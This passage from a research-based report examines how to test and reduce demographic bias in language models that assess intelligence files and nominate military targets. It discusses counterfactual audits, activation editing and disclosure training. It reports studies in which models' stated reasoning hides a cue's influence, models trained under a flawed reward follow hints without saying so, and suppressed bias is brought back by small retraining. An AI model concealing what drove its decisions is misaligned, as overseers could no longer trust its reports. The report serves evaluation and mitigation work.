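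One reason test results may not hold is that the model often misses some signals of a user's race. When asked to name the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time if the prompt stated it, 9 to 36% of the time from first names, and 10% from dialect. A test that relied on names could find no bias because the model did not connect the names with the group.

A signal can also change an answer when the model infers no group. OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect produced larger racial differences in its answers than in the other two models' answers. Dialect changes the grammar and vocabulary of a request, and the type of signal accounted for 45% of the variation in the prompts' reading level. If a threat file consisted of transcribed calls, a farmer's way of speaking might raise or lower his score through wording alone. The model's reasons would then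 not mention his ethnicity because the model had not inferred it.

The researchers recommend using several realistic signals and reporting each result separately, along with the range, instead of a single average. They also recommend auditing each signal before drawing conclusions from it. For threat files, that would mean asking the model in a separate run who it takes the subject to be, and checking whether the edit also changed the text's length, reading level or tone.

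### Implausible files, judging errors and refusals

Changing a person's age or sex can make a file implausible. A woman of 60 who rents a room above a repair shop and makes overnight trips to a border town may be unusual in some districts, and the model might react to the oddity. The edit can also imply a change in another relevant fact. If few women in the district drive, a model might infer that she had a driver, and therefore an accomplice. The tester can reduce this risk by stating the linked fact in both versions, for example that the subject travels by bus. People who know the district could then read one version from each pair and mark any that seem odd.

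Using real documents doesn't avoid the problem. Lukk wrote the 75 aid requests by hand because real ones never come in sets that differ in only one respect, and making them equally long and urgent would have meant rewriting them anyway. To keep the invented requests realistic, Lukk matched their length and typical contents to 1.29 million GoFundMe campaigns. An army could match its test files to its own archive in the same way.

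Testers usually leave the reading of the model's reasons to another language model, and this judge makes mistakes. Suppose it reports that the model cited age in 12% of discordant pairs. The tester checks a sample by hand and finds that the judge catches 95% of real citations but also reports one in 10% of the cases that have none. The corrected rate is

(0.12 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) ≈ 0.02

The model cited age in about 2% of the pairs, and about four in five of the reported citations were the judge's errors. A corrected figure based on a small hand-checked sample would be very uncertain.

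The judge can also go wrong by guessing from the answer. In the giraffe experiment, Betley and colleagues replaced every number in the reasoning with an X before the judge read it, so the judge could not see which side of the threshold the estimate fell on and had to rely on what the model had written about the bet. Someone testing a model on threat files could similarly remove the final answer, which would make the judge less likely to assume that age had influenced a nomination merely because the subject was young.

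Results also depend on how the question to the judge or the model is worded. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to choose the purpose of a request from a list, the models picked a fairness test for 74% of the disguised rankings that contained no demographic contrast. When the models described the purpose in their own words, they called only 2% of the disguised demographic rankings fairness tests. Including cases with no contrast to detect shows how often a measure raises a false alarm.

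Refusals can distort a comparison too. Shafiei and colleagues left one model, Command R7B, out of their main results because it gave no valid answer to 91.3% of the key questions. The problem is harder to see when a model refuses less often. In this invented example, a model reads 1,000 files in two versions:

| Subject | Refused | Answered | Nominated | Share of answers | Share of all files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
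| Man of 25 | 400 | 600 | 240 | 40% | 24% |
| Man of 60 | 100 | 900 | 360 | 40% | 36% |

A tester who discards refusals finds no age effect, although the model refused to assess the younger men much more often. Counting refusals as a third possible answer and comparing their frequency between versions reveals the difference. A refusal's effect on the subject depends on what happens next. If an analyst takes over the refused files, the younger men get human scrutiny more often, which could help or harm them.

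### Testing the system in use

Most published tests reach commercial models through a public programming interface. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) notes that such an interface may not be tied to a fixed version of the model, so the company can change the model behind it. A military version may also have different instructions, extra training or different tools, and outsiders cannot test a classified configuration. Passing a test in one format also doesn't show that a model would pass in another. The models in Lukk's study favored Black claimants when they rated one request at a time but showed no such preference when they ranked requests side by side.

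Outsiders could still write the test files and scoring rules, and cleared staff could run the tests on the actual system. Chupilkin stored the model's identifier, the provider and a timestamp with every answer. Similar records would show which version a result applies to and when an update has made the result out of date.

An armed force could also test the model on its real files. For each file the model assesses, the system could make a copy with one cue changed, run it in the background and keep the result from anyone who handles target nominations. The copies would arrive in the usual format with the usual instructions, so little would mark them as a test. The force would still need to check the copies for implausible edits and keep them strictly separate from real cases, so that an invented suspect never reached a target list. No armed force is publicly known to do this.

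Testing only the final answer would miss changes made earlier, such as a summary that omits the cousin's wedding from the young man's file. Huijzer and Chen had models summarize requests, removed the words that revealed identity, and asked for a decision based on each summary. They found little bias, apart from an age effect for GPT-3.5 in English. The same procedure would work at each step of a targeting process, but it would have to be repeated whenever the army replaced a model.

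## What reduces a cue's influence, and what only hides it?

If a test shows that a subject's age changes a model's nominations, any remedy has to be judged on two criteria. The nominations should change less when the age changes, and the model's stated reasons should report any effect that remains.

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, combine the two in one figure, the share of all answers that a cue changes without the reasoning disclosing it:

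undisclosed influence = influence rate × (1 − disclosure rate)

In the worked example with 1,000 threat files, 90 pairs (9%) were discordant and the reasoning cited age in 12% of them, so the undisclosed influence was 0.09 × 0.88, or about 8%. Halving the number of discordant pairs would cut it to 4%. Raising the disclosure rate to 56% instead would also cut it to 4%. The model would still nominate the same young men because of their age, but an officer could see the reason and object to it.

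### Instructions not to discriminate

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested several such sentences on Anthropic's Claude 2.0 in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They used files of about a paragraph each, covering 70 decisions that included loans, parole and security clearances. With no added instruction, the model favored women and non-white people over a 60-year-old white man, and it treated people over 60 worse than younger people.

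Tamkin and colleagues then added a statement that discrimination is illegal, or a request to decide as if the file left out the person's protected characteristics. Either one reduced the average gap to about 0.15 on the log-odds scale, a difference that would move a 50% chance of a yes to 54%. A model could also shrink the gap by giving everyone the same answer, so they compared the new decisions with the old ones. The correlation was about 0.92, which means the instructions had left most of the model's judgments unchanged.

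Tamkin and colleagues cautioned that longer documents, such as resumes, might change the results. Work by Karvonen and Marks supports this caution. They found large gaps in realistic hiring prompts even though every prompt included one of four instructions: a reminder of the law, a warning taken from Tamkin and colleagues, a request to check for hidden assumptions, or a detailed set of fairness principles.

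Other experiments also found instructions unreliable. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a benchmark in which typical characteristics imply a person's group, found that a fairness instruction cut bias by 59% on average across 11 models, though the effect varied widely between models. Showing the models worked examples brought bias by gender, region and religion close to zero, but bias by caste stayed more than four times as high as any other kind. If that is because developers have paid less attention to caste, bias by tribe or clan could persist in the same way when models assess intelligence files. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of hiring, neither of two mitigation prompts removed the bias or consistently did better than no instruction.

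A model may be unable to ignore a detail it has read. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the decisions models made when told to ignore a detail with those they made when the detail was missing. Telling models to ignore the detail, or to imagine not knowing it, did not bring their decisions closer to those they made without it, and sometimes moved them further away.

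An instruction can also make the reasons a model gives less accurate. When Duzan and Stickland told models to concentrate on practical factors, the irrelevant detail kept nearly all its influence but became harder to find in the reasoning. An officer reading that reasoning would have concluded that the instruction had worked.

Requiring a model to explain its judgment does not reliably reduce a cue's influence either. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, had 18 models judge resumes with and without a request for a two- or three-sentence explanation. With the explanation, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups in head-to-head comparisons rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points. The gap shrank for some models and grew for others, so the increase may be noise.

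The explanations don't disclose the cue either. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) asked models to choose between physicians and give reasons. The physicians' sex accounted for 3.0% of the measured influence on the choices, and their ethnicity for 3.5%. Of the 21,143 reasons, at most about six mentioned sex and at most about six mentioned ethnicity. Depending on the model, 57 to 91% of the reasons cited patients' ratings of the physicians, which did influence the choices.

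### Deleting identifying details

Deleting a person's name, sex and age from a document may not remove their influence if other details still suggest them. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, had 20 models choose between a man and a woman. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the labels swapped the second time. When being chosen was desirable, as with a promotion or a mortgage, the models picked the woman 56.4% of the time. Deleting the field that stated each person's gender reduced this only to 54.1%, probably because the names remained.

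Deletion worked better for ethnicity. The models had chosen white candidates slightly less often than others, and this gap disappeared without the ethnicity field, even though the names still hinted at ethnicity. The models also showed little gender preference when being chosen was bad for the person. In decisions such as which of two suspects the police should arrest, they picked the man 51.3% of the time. These decisions resemble target nomination more than promotions do, but the models had to pick one of the two people, whereas an analyst can nominate nobody.

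Deleting the names as well still leaves other clues. Tan and colleagues wrote 100 resumes without names and made 40 versions of each, differing only in the person's languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Models could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from these details. Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 score of 0.97, which fell to 0.13 when the researchers removed the languages along with the other details. Hobbies and activities revealed gender. The models generally favored resumes that suggested Chinese or white men, and ranked those that suggested Indian or Malay women among the lowest.

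An army can't remove the language of an intercepted phone call as easily as a recruiter can delete a line about languages from a resume. Removing this cue might not help much anyway, because the models in *Beyond the Name* inferred people's backgrounds from resumes that all had the same language line.

In *Beyond the Name*, however, the inferred background barely changed the scores. Resumes that suggested a minority background scored within 0.13 points, on a 100-point scale, of those that suggested an Anglo-Australian one. Tan and colleagues found larger disparities partly because they counted who got the top score for each job, so a one-point difference could decide the outcome. Similarly, if dozens of people score close to the cutoff for a threat list, a small shift in scores decides who is on it.

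Deletion also removes facts that protect people. In the invented town of 10,000, calls to a weapons courier gave a man of fighting age an 80% chance of being a fighter and a woman of 60 a 6% chance. Without their ages and sexes, a model would have to start from the town's average of 1%, and the same calls would give each of them a 50% chance, making him somewhat safer but putting her in much greater danger.

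Deletion would also have removed the reports of children in the Uruzgan convoy, and planners need to know who is in a building to estimate civilian harm. An army could try deleting only the details that count against people and keeping "woman" and "child", but the model could then infer that a file with neither word probably describes a man.

Even deleting a label might hurt the people it describes. In the everyday dilemmas that Shafiei and colleagues used, most models became harsher when they had to infer a person's identity.

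A redacted file can still be useful for comparison. In the self-blinding experiments, each model saw its own answer to a redacted version of the prompt. The models' decisions then came close to their blind ones, although some models occasionally overrode them. An army could do something similar with nominations by running each file twice, once redacted and once complete, and showing a reviewer both results. The complete file would still include the information about children. If only the complete file led to a nomination, the cause would be either the redacted details or chance, and the reviewer could look at those details first.

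### Editing the model's internal representation

Karvonen and Marks took another approach. They let the model read the names and pronouns, then changed its activations so that these could have less effect. Their method has four steps:

1. They ran the model on short texts about people of two groups, such as men and women, and averaged the activations for each group. They did this separately for every layer, the successive stages of the model's computation. The texts came from the data set of Tamkin and colleagues.
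2. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that numbers that vary a lot in any text would not dominate. They then scaled the result to length 1. The outcome, *u*, is the direction in which the two groups differ.
3. They calculated how far along *u* each group's average lies, and took the midpoint, *b*.
4. When the model read a new resume, they moved every activation *v* along *u* until it sat at the midpoint: *v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*.

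Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the men's average is (10, 5), the women's is (2, 2), and the standard deviations are 2 and 1. The difference between the averages is (8, 3). Dividing by the standard deviations gives (4, 3), and scaling to length 1 gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). Along this direction, the men's average lies at 11 and the women's at 2.8, so the midpoint is 6.9. An activation of (9, 4) lies at 9.6, and the edit moves it to (6.84, 2.38), which lies at 6.9. Since every activation ends up at 6.9, this direction no longer separates men from women.

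Karvonen and Marks first tried the simpler method of setting the position to zero, but the Gemma 3 models could then no longer give valid answers. With the midpoint, the gaps in interview rates were typically under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5, even in the realistic prompts where instructions had failed. The edit also worked for the college affiliations, although the researchers had built it from texts that signaled race more directly.

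They checked what the edit cost with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam:

| Model | Score before the edit | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

In settings that had shown no bias, the share of candidates the models accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

This edit has the strongest results in hiring of any remedy for influence, but nobody has published a test of it on threat files. It requires access to the model's weights, so an army could apply it to an open-weight model but would need the developer's help with a commercial one. Karvonen and Marks did not study age, which would be harder to handle because using one midpoint between "25" and "60" might also blur the difference between an adult and a child, as deletion can.

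Editing a model's activations doesn't always remove most of a bias. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) edited activations in six models to weaken their preference for standard English. The edits reduced every measure of bias more than prompting or a light form of retraining did, but one measure fell by only 7 to 21%.

Equal answers also don't prove that a model has lost an association. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary draft, tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a white applicant. The model approved both groups at the same rate, but the difference between its activations for the two groups grew from layer to layer. Adding that difference back in the middle layers reversed nearly all the decisions in one direction.

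The researchers multiplied the difference by as much as 40 before adding it, so the reversals do not show what the model would do in ordinary use. But they suggest that training had suppressed the effect of race on the answer without erasing race from the model. The researchers deliberately brought the bias back by retraining fewer than 6,000 of the model's roughly 12 billion parameters. An army that trained a model on its own files could undo a fairness correction by accident, so it would have to repeat its tests afterward.

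### Training a model to disclose the cue

Another approach is to accept that a cue affects the answer and train the model to write that it does. Turpin and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, using exam questions with hints pointing to a wrong answer. They found cases where a hint had changed the answer but the reasoning didn't mention it. A second model edited the reasoning to acknowledge the hint, and the researchers trained Llama on the edited versions. For comparison, they trained another copy to ignore hints.

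They then continued training all the models with a flawed reward that gave credit for following the hints. These are the results for hints that were not in the first round of training:

| Model | Followed the hint | Disclosed it when following | Followed it without disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| Trained to disclose | Slightly more than the original | 43% | 6% |
| Trained to ignore hints | 2.5% | 4% | 2.5% |
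| Original, after flawed reward | Over 99% | 11% | 88% |
| Trained to disclose, after flawed reward | Over 99% | 94% | 6% |
| Trained to ignore hints, after flawed reward | Over 99% | 1% | 99% |

At first, training the model to ignore hints worked better, reducing their influence by three-quarters, while training for disclosure increased it slightly. The flawed reward reversed the ranking because it taught every model to follow hints, and only the one trained for disclosure kept reporting that it did. Something similar could happen if an army trained a model to reproduce its analysts' past nominations and those analysts had relied on age. A model that had learned to ignore age would then learn to use it again, and its stated reasons would probably not mention age.

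Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, scored whether a model's reasoning disclosed the influence of a hint. They ran the model on a question with the hint and again without it. A second model read the reasoning from the first run and predicted the answer in the other. If the prediction was wrong, the tested model rewrote its reasoning to state how the hint had influenced it, and they trained it to prefer the new version. Applied to threat files, this method would reward reasoning about a 25-year-old man only if a reader could tell from it whether the model would also have nominated him at 60.

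On one set of logic questions, the training raised the share of hint-driven answers that a monitor caught from 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. It worked far better than instructions to reason faithfully and lowered accuracy by only one or two points. Hase and Potts point out that a model trained this way may still follow the hints. One of their models argued that eating a husband's last donut was wrong, then wrote that it would answer "no" because the user thought so.

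The method improved detection much less for hints against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. A score that combines catches and false alarms rose from 53% to 57% for these hints, compared with 34% to 72% for hints in favor of an answer. In threat assessment, the method might therefore reveal that youth had led to one man's nomination but miss that old age had kept another man off the list.

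Both studies trained on planted hints, which are easy to name. The influence of a person's age may be spread over many small judgments about calls and trips, and neither study shows that a model can learn to report that kind of influence. Both studies also dealt with the chain of thought. In Young's comparison, models often acknowledged a hint in the chain of thought but not in the answer, so the training would also have to cover the rationale.

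OpenAI has also experimented with confessions, which are separate from the model's answer and chain of thought. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, researchers trained GPT-5 to report after some tasks whether it had broken OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* reports that the model often admitted faults it had hidden in its answer, even when it had written no chain of thought. Most failed confessions came from unclear instructions or mistakes the model had not detected. A confession might well omit an age effect for the same reason, if the model had not detected it.

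### Re-running each nomination with the cue changed

An armed force could also use the altered copies from a background test to check individual nominations. A program would change one cue at a time, such as the subject's age, sex, name, religion, home district or dress, and the model would assess each copy several times. With 500 nominations, six cues and five repeats, that is 15,000 extra runs. Running each unchanged file another five times for comparison adds 2,500.

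If each run took 11 minutes, as Mythos Preview's did on Anthropic's long files, the 17,500 runs would take about 3,200 hours of model time, or 32 hours with 100 copies running in parallel. Runs on short summaries would take far less time.

An agency could need fewer test runs if it started with the unclear files, since Guey and colleagues found that personal details had almost no effect when calls described violence in progress. Arcuschin and colleagues cut about a third of their runs by stopping early when a result was already clear or had no real chance of becoming clear.

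The reviewer would then read a line such as "nominated in 5 of 5 runs as written, 1 of 5 with the subject aged 60". This makes the reasons more accurate without any training, because the line is a record of what the model did. The line doesn't reduce the influence of age unless someone acts on it, perhaps by requiring independent evidence before such a nomination goes further.

With five repeats, the two versions of a file can differ by chance. If the model were completely undecided about a file and ignored the cue, the versions would still differ by four or five nominations about 2% of the time. If every file were that close, the agency could see around 60 such gaps in its 3,000 comparisons. Running more repeats on the flagged files would remove most of them.

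The unchanged files need fresh runs because the original nominations are a selected group. In the worked example, 62 men were nominated only at 25 and 28 only at 60. If every real subject were 25, an agency that re-ran only its nominations at age 60 would see the 62 drop off the list but would miss the 28. Even a model that ignored age would seem to favor nominating the young, because random changes between runs could only remove people from the list. Fresh runs of the unchanged files correct for this, but they don't find people whom a cue kept off the list. To find them, the agency would also have to re-run a sample of the files it had not nominated.

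The greater weakness is that swaps miss cues nobody thought to list. Having a model propose the cues, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, reduces this problem. But a program can swap a detail without changing the case only if the detail isn't evidence. Changing a subject's late nights to early ones removes a hint that he is young, but it also changes the case against him. And if the model gives late nights too much weight for everyone, which would mostly harm young men, none of the six swaps would show it.

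### Reviewing nominations in batches

People who examine one decision at a time are bad at noticing this sort of pattern, and more explanation may not help them. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), participants judged a predictive model that the researchers knew was unfair. The groups given the most explanatory information were the most likely to rate it as fair. Only three participants partly identified what drove its predictions.

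A batch review compares many files, including those of people the model did not nominate. A reviewer might find that when a file contains a new phone, the rationale mentions it for 80% of young men and 20% of everyone else. Each rationale is accurate, and none reveals the difference on its own. Batch review can also detect the effect of the late nights, because it compares results and doesn't need a list of cues. Rozado recommends such monitoring even when a system hides gender and ethnicity from the model.

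Unequal nomination rates alone do not show that the model used a cue. Here is an invented month with 500 nominations:

| Evidence in the file | Young men assessed | Nominated | Others assessed | Nominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 400 | 320 (80%) | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| Weak | 600 | 60 (10%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| All files | 1,000 | 380 (38%) | 850 | 120 (14%) |

Overall, the model nominated young men almost three times as often as others. The gap arose because more of the young men had strong evidence against them. Whenever the evidence was equally strong, the model treated young men and others alike.

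That conclusion depends on who sorted the files into strong and weak. If the same model did it, or if an earlier summary had left out innocent explanations for the young men's trips, the labels would already be biased. People could sort a sample from the raw reports, with ages and sexes removed, before seeing the model's answers. Removing these details is less risky here because nobody is nominating anyone on the basis of the redacted files.

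Equalizing the rates would be a poor goal in any case. Rozado notes that when an outcome is more common in one group than another, no imperfect system can equalize both its false alarms and its precision across the groups. Suppose a model nominates 90% of the fighters and 5% of the non-fighters in the invented town, whatever their age or sex. Among men of fighting age, it would nominate about 86 fighters and 120 others, so 42% of its nominations would be right. Among everyone else, it would nominate four or five fighters and about 375 others, so only about 1% would be right. Equal precision would require a much stricter standard of evidence for women, children and the old, which means openly letting age and sex affect the answer.
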